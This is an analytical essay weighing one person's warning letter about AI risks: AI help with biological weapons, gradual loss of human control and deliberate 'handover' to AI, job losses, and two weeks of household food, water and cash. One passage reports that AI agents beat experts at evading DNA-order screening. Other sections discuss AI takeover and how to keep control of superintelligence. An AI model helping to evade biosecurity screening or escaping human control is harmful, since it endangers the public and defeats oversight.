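Some of the most urgent warnings come from the people who run AI companies, who may have seen test results that the public hasn't. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who trained as a biologist, wrote in January that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in June he and the heads of AI at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter calling for more safeguards against AI-derived biological weapons.

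Axios also cited a survey of 272 researchers that put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities at 12 per cent by 2030, and at more than 20 per cent without efforts to reduce the risk. Those figures include dangerous abilities other than helping with weapons, so they are not the odds of an engineered plague. An event could count as a catastrophe if it caused one million deaths, about a fifteenth of the WHO's estimate for COVID, or if it caused $100 billion of damage and no deaths.

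Other specialists put more weight on practical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that AI makes information easier to get, but that beginners still face significant barriers in the laboratory. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives some support to that view. In the 1990s the cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks apparently killed nobody.

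These positions conflict less than they seem to, since someone can believe that a beginner would probably fail today and still be alarmed by how quickly the models are improving. They differ mainly on how long the practical barrier will last. Better models could catch more of a beginner's mistakes, and laboratory robots could replace some of the manual work. According to the same review, AI agents have already beaten the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks.

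In 2027, a trained person or a small group using AI to fill gaps in their knowledge is more worrying than an untrained person with a chatbot. The evidence doesn't suggest that the untrained person could create a pandemic, but researchers know much less about how much AI would help the others. Jurkovic's 1 per cent is a guess about a very rare event, but the trials don't show that it is absurdly high.

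### Stopping an attack at the later stages

An attacker with perfect instructions still needs materials, which gives defenders another chance to stop an attack. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, many of which check who the customer is and compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. But an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders, so screening protects people only if every supplier does it.

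AI may also make screening harder. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert on a test of evading it. SecureBio ran a similar test on a version of Astra with its biological restrictions removed, and gave a model's answer full marks for the first time. Its experts weren't sure the answer would work in practice. Neither result shows that a real order would get through, but both are reasons to update the screening software before someone tries.

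There appears to be no public trial of whether AI helps people release a biological weapon, and it is hard to see how a realistic one could be ethical. Defences after a release are mostly ordinary public health measures, such as testing sewage for unfamiliar germs, stockpiling good masks, improving ventilation and developing vaccines quickly. They don't depend on knowing who made a disease or whether a chatbot helped, and they would be just as useful against the next natural pandemic.

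## Decisions and jobs passing to machines

The third danger in Jurkovic's letter, as Faisal summarizes it, is that political and business leaders will hand too much decision-making power to machines. This can happen without an attacker. For example, a company might let AI choose its suppliers because it chooses well, and a ministry might let it assess benefit claims because it works quickly. A few years later, neither would have staff who could do the job without it. Jurkovic's prediction that most of today's jobs could disappear within a decade depends on the same process, because employers replace workers when a machine is better or cheaper.

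AI can now do far more paid work than it could a year ago, but few people are known to have lost their jobs to it. A loss of political power would be harder to measure, and the case for expecting one rests mainly on an argument about why institutions serve people.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes that argument in six steps, without assuming a sudden takeover or AI systems plotting together.

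1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They vote, strike and choose what to buy, and they also do the work and thinking that the systems can't run without. It's easy to miss how much the work matters, because no society has ever gone without it.
3. As AI takes over the work and thinking, people lose both kinds of influence. A strike by workers nobody needs achieves nothing.
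4. Some institutions already profit from harming people, and AI can help them do it more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can spend the money on lobbying against rules that would protect workers.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and may struggle even to stay alive.

For more than a century, about 60 per cent of US economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money to spend, and most of them earn it by working. If the money went mainly to the owners of AI, companies would have less reason to make things for everyone else.

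Governments depend on people too. They need taxpayers, so they benefit from educating people and keeping them productive. They also need police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to shoot at a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to an oil state, which can ignore its citizens more easily because it doesn't rely on their taxes. Such a government could still hold elections, but it would lose less by ignoring the results.

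People might find it hard to take these decisions and jobs back, for several reasons. A company that went back to human managers would be slower than its competitors. Firms and students stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so eventually there may be nobody left who can do the work. And people who wanted to change course would already have lost much of their bargaining power.

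Jurkovic's word "disempowered" would fit both a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, which might not look like a disaster, people get richer, crime falls and public services improve, but nobody can change where society is heading. In the harsher one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable.

### Objections to the argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies to pay everyone an income, would leave people dependent for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. People would then need the state to stay generous for reasons other than self-interest.

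Some states do stay generous. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, partly because pensioners vote. These cases show that laws and habits can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because Norway still relies on human soldiers and officials, and most voters expect to be pensioners one day.

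The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which losing influence leads to further loss, but few in which it provokes people to stop it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

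Jedlička also doubts that every country would go the same way. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over how companies use AI.

This makes it less likely that people will lose power smoothly, but they could still lose it after a struggle. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to make protest harder. Resistance is probably most likely to work if it comes early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

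A further objection is that if everyone had an honest AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues think good behaviour by each system isn't enough, because every AI could follow its instructions while competition still pushed society as a whole in the wrong direction. Their argument seems right about competition between companies, but it is less convincing about governments, which can change the rules of competition if enough voters understand what is happening.

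Gradual disempowerment doesn't support Jurkovic's date very well. Elections, budgets and hiring usually take longer than four years to change a society enough to make everyone powerless. That could happen by the end of 2030 only if the process ran very fast or an AI system seized control outright.

### Decisions that governments and armies have already delegated

Governments delegated judgement to software before modern AI existed. From 2015, Australia's government let a computer system estimate people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and demanded repayments from anyone who seemed to have received too much welfare. The method was wrong for people with irregular work. The scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

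Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, officials adopted it because checking each case by hand cost more. The government dropped the method in late 2019 and later refunded the money. So people can take a decision back from a machine, although here it took more than four years and the victims had to go to court.

The best-known military case is disputed. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an article in +972 Magazine, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as tools for analysts. If the officers' account is accurate, a person formally approved each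 target but relied mostly on the system's output, which a rule requiring "a human in the loop" would not prevent.

In America, Anthropic has tried to limit how the Defense Department uses its models, according to Twin Cities Business' *Open Letter*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless said in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) includes this and several of his other remarks. His reasoning illustrates how competition can lead each side to automate for fear that the other will do it first, even if both sincerely want humans to decide.

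### Whether to hand over control on purpose

By November 2026, people in the field were openly arguing about whether humanity should deliberately give up control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes "handover" as a future in which people entrust their direction to a godlike AI and live comfortably under it. An employee of a large AI company told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but couldn't see another option once superintelligence existed. He still thought it was much better than everyone dying.

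Others think letting AI make the decisions would be a good outcome. They argue that if an AI could cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, more people would die if humans stayed in charge. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should replace human drivers once statistics show the cars are safer.

The comparison with self-driving cars is limited. Anyone can count crashes, and a regulator can take the cars off the road if crashes increase. But there is no agreed way to measure how well someone runs a country, and people might be unable to remove a superhuman AI that was already running one.

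Nobody has good figures on how many people in AI want a handover. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate of 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community. Teslo published her essay only three weeks after moving to San Francisco, so her figure is an impression rather than a survey result. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls the idea a "silent consensus", though he told Mills that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good.

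Mills's sources described support for handoverism as common inside Anthropic. Amodei has said that society should turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but also that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic replied that he has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei also rejected the charge, but Williams didn't believe him because other leaders at the company had been more explicit. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record and thought the accusation came largely from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

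Part of this disagreement is about wording. Mowshowitz pointed out that an AI coding assistant already makes decisions on his behalf. He can overrule it or close the program. Giving AI authority that nobody can withdraw would be more serious, and a long series of small, sensible delegations could have that result without anyone choosing it.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

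Under their proposal, developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) noted that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

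OpenAI suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may be useful for comparing models, but it is an odd way to compare AI with people. Shlegeris and colleagues had already found in 2022, in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, that even small models beat people at that task. OpenAI also suggested setting the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the real concern but harder to quantify.

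Mowshowitz agrees that people should keep control, but complains that the companies have no plan for doing so. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, for example, proposes using trustworthy AI to watch and restrain the rest. That would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to impose one. Mowshowitz concludes that every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

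Jurkovic may be too quick to dismiss partial measures, such as reserving certain decisions for people by law. But his main complaint is fair, because a company that promises to keep people in control of AI much smarter than they are should be able to explain how it will do that.

### What has happened to jobs so far

In the first stage of gradual disempowerment, employers stop needing workers, which should show up in labour statistics. US unemployment was only 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), although hiring had stalled.

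Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3 per cent of the 1.7 million or so people American employers normally lay off or dismiss each month. The count may be too high, because companies can use AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway, or too low, because it leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill.

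Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which is more than all the layoffs it counted. But few graphic designers will benefit from those construction jobs, and some of the work will end when the buildings are finished.

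In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he didn't see a "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this with Amodei's earlier warnings of a white-collar bloodbath.

Economists are more worried about what comes next. That same month, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives signed a statement calling for preparations to begin now. The signatories included Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Nobel laureates who had been sceptical about the risk, as the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported. Economists disagree on the forecast, though. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) mentions a June Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, in which eight expected AI to make no net difference to the number of jobs, five expected losses and three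 expected growth.

### Why ability can rise faster than unemployment

AI's ability to do paid work has grown quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects, with evaluators judging whether the results are at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

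A rise like that might barely affect employment at first. Suppose a firm has 100 projects that would each take a person ten hours. It gives them all to AI, a person spends one hour checking each result, and people redo the failures from scratch.

| AI's success rate | Human hours needed (1,000 without AI) | Projects customers must order to keep everyone busy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1,075 | AI wastes time, so the firm doesn't use it |
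| 41.3% | 687 | About 146 |
| 95% | 150 | About 667 |

In the first row, checking takes more time than the AI saves. In the second, AI saves nearly a third of the work, but lower prices might bring in enough extra orders to prevent job losses. In the third, customers would have to order almost seven times as much to keep all the staff, and in most trades they wouldn't. Employment could therefore hold up for years while AI improves, then fall quickly.

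Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages have a similar turning point. Wages rise at first because AI makes people more productive at the tasks they still do, then collapse before AI has taken over the last task, once too few tasks are left for everyone who needs work. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore good evidence that the collapse hasn't begun, but not that it won't come.

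Real jobs also include a lot that the index doesn't test. Its projects, like METR's tasks, come with clear instructions, while an employee has to notice problems, deal with colleagues and take the blame for mistakes. In some professions, the law requires a qualified person to sign off the work. Firms also need time to reorganise, even after the technology is good enough.

### What "most jobs in ten years" would require

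"Most" means more than half. Half of all jobs would be gone after ten years if about 6.7 per cent of the remaining jobs disappeared each year. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so at that rate it would lose about 10.7 million in the first year, or nearly 900,000 a month.

About 20 million Americans are laid off or dismissed in a normal year, and around 40 million more quit, but employers hire about as many people as they lose, so total employment hardly changes. A net loss of 10.7 million jobs in one year would be more than the roughly 8.7 million lost in the entire slump after the 2008 financial crisis. If no new jobs replaced the lost jobs, unemployment would rise from 4 per cent to more than 10 per cent within a year, and to about 52 per cent after ten years.

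The monthly loss would also be about 180 times the average in Goldman's count. The losses could start later, but they would then have to happen faster.

| Share of jobs gone by late 2036 | When the losses begin | Yearly rate | US jobs lost in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Now | 6.7% | 10.7 million |
| Half | Late 2031 | 12.9% | 20.7 million |
| Half | Late 2034 | 29.3% | 46.9 million |
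| Four-fifths | Now | 14.9% | 23.8 million |

Jassem (2026), in *What happens to jobs if AI gets very good, very fast?*, reported on Anthropic research into how job losses could rise as AI improves. In a severe scenario, one in five white-collar jobs would be gone in four years. That falls short of the first row, because it is about 5.4 per cent a year and only among white-collar workers.

Jurkovic's prediction also covers the whole world, which makes it harder to fulfil. About a quarter of the world's workers are in farming, and many more build, cook, drive or look after people. AI that could do every office job would still leave most of these people employed. To eliminate most jobs everywhere by 2036, companies would need to build capable robots in enormous numbers and sell them for less than the wages of poorly paid workers. That could happen if superhuman AI arrives in the next few years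 and designs such robots, but factories, mines and power stations would still take time to build.

His wording also mixes up the loss of most current jobs with mass unemployment. Most of today's jobs could disappear without leaving most people unemployed if people moved into other work, as they did when farm work declined over the twentieth century. Mass unemployment would require AI to take the new jobs as well. Kulveit and colleagues think it might, because earlier machines replaced particular tasks while AI could replace human thinking in general. On present evidence, a large loss of office jobs within ten years is plausible, but the disappearance of most jobs worldwide is unlikely without superhuman AI and a huge supply of robots.

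### Plans for the next one to five years

Jurkovic's warning about education, careers and families is easier to believe, because AI could upset a person's plans without raising national unemployment much. When firms stop hiring, most workers keep their jobs, but people looking for their first job suffer. A new graduate could face a very bad job market while the unemployment rate stayed near 4 per cent.

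Students are already avoiding computer science. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American universities fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, agreed that it might not be a great time to choose the subject.

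They could be right about programming and still be taking a risk, because nobody knows which office jobs AI will take over next. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2027 will graduate in 2031, and the best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in just over a year. That is a reason to prefer training that leads to several kinds of work, but a weak reason to skip training, since people who skip it will be worse off if employers still need skilled staff.

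Expectations about AI can themselves do damage. Jedlička compares them to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. If students avoid a profession and employers stop training beginners because both expect AI to take over, the profession will shrink even if AI disappoints. Employers would then be short of experienced people in the 2030s, and some would give the work to AI because they had no one else to do it.

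## Two weeks of food, water and cash

Jurkovic advises households to keep two weeks of food and water, plus some cash in case online banking fails. This is cheap to do, unlike most of what the letter asks for. Readers can also check the advice against what governments and relief organisations already recommend.

Neither Faisal nor RT en Español reported how many litres of water to store, which food to buy or how much cash to withdraw for the two weeks. They also didn't mention prescriptions, baby formula or cooking without electricity. Jurkovic may have addressed some of this on X, but ordinary emergency guidance covers most of it.

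### How two weeks compares with official advice

The American Red Cross also recommends two weeks of supplies at home, plus a three-day kit for evacuations. On Ready.gov, its emergency-planning site, the federal government recommends enough for "several days". Both recommend one US gallon of water per person per day. Washington State and Oregon, where a very large earthquake is possible, ask residents to be ready for two weeks. So does Hawaii, where relief would have to come by sea or air.

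European governments mostly advise people to prepare for less than two weeks. On 22 October, Britain launched Be Ready, a three-year campaign that advises households to prepare for three days. France, Ireland and the Netherlands also advise three days, according to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026). The European Commission set a minimum of 72 hours in its 2025 preparedness strategy. *JD Vance says Americans don’t need to stock up* (John, 2026) also gives the figures for Germany and Japan.

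| Who gives the advice | Supplies at home |
|---|---|
| Jurkovic | About two weeks |
| American Red Cross | Two weeks |
| Washington State, Oregon, Hawaii | Two weeks |
| Germany | Ten days |
| Sweden | At least a week |
| Japan | At least three days, ideally a week |
| US government (Ready.gov) | Several days |
| Britain, France, Ireland, the Netherlands | Three days |
| European Commission | At least 72 hours |

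Two weeks is therefore normal advice in America but long by European standards. In *33 Countries Are Telling Their Citizens to Stockpile Supplies As Threats Multiply*, an article for the right-wing site PJ Media, Moran (2026) counted 33 governments that urge people to keep some supplies.

The figures differ partly because officials expect people to wait different lengths of time for help. British officials explain in the *Be Ready Checklist* (2026) that households with three days of supplies can manage while support reaches those who need it most. The figures are general ones for storms, power cuts and similar emergencies. No government seems to have published an estimate of how long an AI-assisted attack would last, so Jurkovic reasonably borrowed his two weeks from earthquake and hurricane planning, but he can't have derived the figure from experience with AI.

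### Water

At a gallon each per day, four people need 56 gallons of water for 14 days, or about 212 litres, which weighs 212 kilograms. Eight seven-gallon containers would hold it, but each would weigh more than 26 kilograms when full, which is too heavy for many people to lift. Two-litre drinks bottles are easier to handle, though the family would need 106 of them.

Britain recommends three litres per person a day for drinking alone, or 168 litres for this family over two weeks. The American gallon is about 3.8 litres, which leaves less than a litre per person a day for cooking and washing. It doesn't cover the toilet, since one flush of a modern American toilet can use 1.6 gallons. A family without running water would need rainwater or old bathwater to flush with, or strong bags to line the bowl.

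A household hot-water tank often holds 40 or 50 gallons, which is most of the two-week total for water. People can drink it if they turn off the heater and close the tank's inlet before the water supply becomes contaminated. Many flats have no such tank, so their residents need to store more water.

A family with a stream or a rain barrel nearby can treat that water instead. Boiling it for one minute, or three at high altitude, kills germs. Unscented household bleach also works. The US Environmental Protection Agency recommends adding six drops of 8.25 per cent bleach per gallon of clear water, then waiting 30 minutes. Neither method removes fuel or pesticides, and people in city flats may have no water to treat if the taps stop working.

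### Food

Aid agencies plan rations around an average of 2,100 kilocalories per person per day. At that rate, four people need about 118,000 kilocalories over two weeks. The list below is one way to reach that total with ordinary groceries, using typical calorie values for each food.

| Food | Amount | Kilocalories |
|---|---|---|
| White rice | 8 kg | 28,800 |
| Pasta | 5 kg | 18,000 |
| Oats | 3 kg | 11,400 |
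| Peanut butter | 3 kg | 17,700 |
| Cooking oil | 1.5 litres | 12,200 |
| Tinned beans | 24 tins | 8,400 |
| Tinned fish | 16 tins | 3,200 |
| Nuts and dried fruit | 2 kg | 9,000 |
| Crackers | 2 kg | 9,000 |
| Total | | 117,700 |

This diet is dull and short of vegetables, but it would do for two weeks. The bigger problem is that about 40 per cent of the energy comes from rice and pasta, which need heat and a lot of water. A family with an electric cooker and no camping stove couldn't cook them in a power cut. Replacing them with food that needs no cooking would take about ten extra kilograms of crackers, or more than 130 extra tins of beans.

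British officials avoid this problem by recommending food that needs neither refrigeration nor cooking, such as tinned meat and dried fruit. They also suggest buying what the household usually eats. Children will probably still refuse food they dislike during a blackout, and familiar food is easier to use up before it expires.

Special emergency rations last longer, in some cases 25 years, which suits people who know they won't check their supplies. They usually cost more, and many need added water. The kilocalories on the label are a better guide than the number of servings, because each serving may provide only a couple of hundred.

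The British checklist recommends ready-to-feed formula for babies, since parents may not be able to boil water to make powdered formula safely. Pets also need food and water.

At ordinary American supermarket prices, the groceries in the table would cost very roughly $150 to $200, and 56 gallons of bottled water another $60 to $90. A camping stove with gas, a battery radio and a power bank might add $100. The total is $310 to $390, not counting the cash, which the family keeps. Most of the food is what the family would have bought later anyway. Filling clean bottles from the tap would save most of the cost of the water.

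### Cash

"Some physical cash" could mean $50 or $5,000. Most official guidance is equally vague. Britain's checklist recommends a mix of coins and notes, along with cards, but doesn't specify an amount.

Swedish authorities were more specific, advising people to keep about 1,000 kronor (roughly $105) each in cash in case national payment systems fail, according to Semafor's *UK government urges public to stockpile food* (2026). That is about $420 for a family of four. If the sum is meant to last a week, like Sweden's advice on food, the family would need about $840 for two weeks.

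The Dutch central bank suggests keeping €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, to cover three days. That is €200 for two adults and two children. At the same rate, they would need about €930, or roughly $1,000, for 14 days.

Those larger sums are probably too high for a family that already has two weeks of food, because groceries are much of what people would spend money on. About $400 to $500 seems sensible, with more for anyone who would need to buy a lot of petrol or pay for a room elsewhere.

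Small notes are useful because a shop whose till isn't working may have no change. Four hundred dollars could be ten twenties, ten tens, fourteen fives and thirty ones. Cash machines mostly give out twenties, so the smaller notes would have to come from a bank counter or from change saved while shopping.

When a blackout hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, many shops couldn't take cards, but people with cash could still buy food from shops that stayed open. Cash doesn't help if the shop is closed, and a supermarket may close if its doors, lights and stock system all need electricity.

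### Medicines and power

The deaths blamed on interrupted care after Hurricane Maria suggest that, for someone who depends on daily medicine, an extra two weeks' supply is more important than anything in the food table.

A reserve of prescription medicine also takes longer to get. American insurers usually won't pay for a refill until the previous supply is nearly gone. If a pharmacy allows a patient to refill a 30-day prescription five days early, three early refills would build up 15 spare days. Pharmacies can't refill some controlled drugs even that early, so patients should ask a pharmacist well before they need the reserve. Insulin is normally kept in a refrigerator, but most types last about four weeks at room temperature.

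People who rely on electrical medical equipment need a plan with their doctor and power company. In Britain they can join the free Priority Services Register, so that utilities know which homes may need extra help. Joining takes a few minutes, and for some households it is more useful than storing tinned food.

For everyone else, the main use of electricity in a short outage is to keep a phone working. Palfrey, who runs the MacArthur Foundation, wrote that he had bought a Jackery 300, a portable battery about the size of a small toolbox. It stores about 290 watt-hours, enough to charge a typical phone around 15 times or run a refrigerator for about five hours. Without power, a family can eat the food in the refrigerator first, then the food in the freezer, and the tins last. A full freezer keeps food safe for about two days if nobody opens it.

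A generator runs for longer, but the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates that carbon monoxide from portable generators kills about 100 Americans in a typical year. Generators, charcoal grills and most camping stoves have to be used outdoors, well away from windows.

### How household supplies go wrong

Many people start preparing for an emergency but stop halfway. In *Action stations*, Driscoll (2026), a writer for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, recalled his preparations when Russia put its nuclear forces on alert in 2022. He bought batteries, candles, a camping light and a power pack, then lost interest before he got to food or water. When he asked friends whether they could last several days without power or shops, almost all thought they probably couldn't.

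A household can avoid this by starting with water and medicine, which are the hardest to replace, and leaving gadgets until later. In *Be ready for emergencies*, British officials suggest first checking what is already in the cupboards, then adding an item or two on each shopping trip. Shopping lists aren't always disinterested, either. Even Which?, the British consumer organisation, can earn a commission when readers buy through its retailer links, which appear alongside guides such as Stannard's *Should you have an emergency kit?*

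Oil and nuts go rancid in storage, batteries leak, and people forget what they bought. The British advice is to check expiry dates every six months. Putting new tins at the back of the shelf and eating from the front prevents most spoilage, provided the family bought food it likes.

Cash kept at home can burn or be stolen. Many American home insurance policies cover only about $200 of it, so a family that had $400 stolen would probably not recover it all. Keeping the cash in a small fireproof box and not telling people about it both help. Keeping thousands of dollars in a drawer avoids a small risk of being unable to buy things but creates a larger risk of losing the money.

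If everyone stocked up at once, the buying itself would cause a shortage. If every household in a town bought two extra weeks of food in a single week, demand would triple. The same purchases spread over ten weeks would raise demand by only 20 per cent. When Britain published an earlier version of its advice in May 2024, the British Retail Consortium, which represents supermarkets, warned people not to bulk-buy and said most homes already had enough non-perishable food.

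Someone who buys extra tinned food in January leaves more on the shelves for other people during an emergency in June, which is a good reason to prepare during a quiet month.

### Which dangers the supplies would help with

Two weeks of supplies would be useful for only some of the events in Jurkovic's letter.

| What happens | What the supplies would do |
|---|---|
| Banking or card payments fail for a few days | Cash pays for small purchases where shops can open |
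| Power or water fails for up to two weeks | They cover most basic needs |
| Power or water fails for months | They buy time to leave, or for help to arrive |
| A dangerous disease starts to spread | The family can avoid shops at the beginning |
| Someone loses a job to AI | Very little |
| AI systems take control of society | Nothing |

The third row is the hardest to plan for. After Hurricane Maria, the average home in Puerto Rico went 68 days without water, and a two-week supply would have covered only about a fifth of that. No household could reasonably have stored enough to replace the missing aid. Two weeks of supplies would still have helped, because roads are most likely to be blocked and aid is hardest to find in the first two weeks after a disaster.

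In a pandemic, the supplies would help a household isolate. They would be most useful in the early days, when nobody knew how the disease spread and supermarkets were crowded with frightened shoppers. After that, good masks and ventilation would matter more, and shops would probably reopen or deliver, as they did during COVID. But a much deadlier disease might keep workers at home for longer, and two weeks of supplies could run out.

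The family's $400 in cash wouldn't go far towards the rent if someone lost a job. Larger savings belong in an insured bank account, where they are safe from burglars, but money for an outage has to be kept outside the bank. This creates a small conflict within Jurkovic's advice, and a family with little to spare should probably keep its cash reserve small.

Supplies can't protect anyone against an AI takeover. A family's stored food wouldn't stop a system that could overpower governments and armies, and any survivors under its control would depend on its decisions for far longer than two weeks.

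### Whether such modest advice fits such grave odds

Jurkovic puts the chance of disaster by 2030 near 50 per cent, so his advice to store bottled water may make him seem not to believe his own estimate. Others who give similar odds have made much bigger plans. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*, which summarises a Business Insider article, describes an AI researcher under the pseudonym "Henry" who wants to build a shelter with filtered air and three years of food. He thinks there is roughly a 50 per cent chance that AI will begin to threaten humanity within a few years.

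Three years of food would be about 78 times as much as Jurkovic recommends. At a gallon a day each, a family of four would also need more than 16 tonnes of water. A shelter stocked for that long might save people from an engineered plague if they got inside before they were infected and could stay there. But few families could afford one, and it would be no more use than a two-week supply if a hostile AI controlled the world outside.

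Jurkovic's advice makes more sense if the two parts of the letter address different risks. Households can't prevent the outcomes in his coin toss by storing supplies, and he proposes a political response to those. The food, water and cash are for the less extreme possibility that ordinary services stop for a while and then return. The decision to buy them depends far more on how likely that is, and how much the supplies would help, than on whether his coin-toss estimate is right.

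His own forecasts don't make a strong AI-specific case for the purchase. He gives a 5 per cent chance of a power cut affecting over 10 million people by July 2027. Ten million people are about one in 830 of the world's population, so at 5 per cent, a family picked at random would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of being caught in a power cut of exactly that size. The chance would be higher if the blackout were larger or more likely to hit the family's own country, but it would still be small. His 5 to 20 per cent forecast for the 2027 holidays suggests a greater chance of disruption, but part of that is the chance of a takeover.

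Ordinary emergencies are a better reason to keep these supplies. American electricity customers lost power for an average of about 11 hours in 2024, mostly because of hurricanes, according to the US Energy Information Administration. That average includes many people who lost power briefly and some who lost it for a week. A family could therefore have good reason to store water even if it expects no harm from AI.

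The benefit of extra supplies also falls quickly. The first three days' worth covers most local failures, and the rest of the two weeks' supply covers some bad storms and earthquakes. Beyond that, a family would spend more and more on situations that are rarer and harder to survive at home. Two weeks is a sensible limit for people with the room and the money. For someone in a small flat, three days of water and a week of food would be a good start.

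### The autumn argument about preparing for AI

In mid-October, Landymore had reported on a more ambitious list than Jurkovic's, by Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit. The list was meant to prepare people for cyberattacks that take out banks, electricity grids and the internet. Stuhlmüller recommended weeks of food and water, a few weeks' spending in cash, a hand-cranked radio, and a terminal for Starlink, the satellite internet service. For electricity, he suggested a battery, a generator and solar panels.

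The cash is the biggest difference from ordinary guidance. The average American household spends about $1,500 a week, so three weeks of spending is about $4,500. Much of that normally goes to housing, insurance and other bills that few people could or would pay in cash during an outage. The satellite terminal is useful for someone who has to work or coordinate help, but most families could get essential news from a cheap radio.

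Landymore called the recommendations paranoid. That seems fair if the whole list is treated as a standard for every home, but less fair for the food, water and radio, which governments recommended long before AI agents were a common worry.

The subject reached a wider audience after a run of outages in November. On the 16th, the same day customers of several large American banks had trouble accessing their money, Laura Ingraham of Fox News asked Vice President JD Vance whether Americans should be "prepping for something". Ray (2026) reported in *JD Vance Dismisses Fears of Impending Crisis After Tech Outages* that Vance said friends had asked him whether to build a bunker or stock up on food and water, and that his answer was no. He saw no crisis coming, but said "you have to be prepared for everything".

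Taken literally, Vance's advice contradicts Ready.gov, where his own government tells people to keep several days of food and water. He may have meant only that nobody needed to rush out and buy things because of that week's outages. But a viewer could easily have concluded that ordinary supplies were unnecessary, and he missed a chance to mention the standard advice. He spoke ten days before Jurkovic posted his letter, so he wasn't replying to it.

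John contrasted Vance's reassurance with a Pentagon plan called FORTRESS. According to internal planning documents, it would require every major military base in the continental United States to keep its essential operations going for at least 90 days without outside help. A base has to keep working during a war, when an enemy may be attacking the grid, while a family usually needs to last only until help arrives or it can leave. The plan therefore doesn't prove that officials expect something they won't tell the public.

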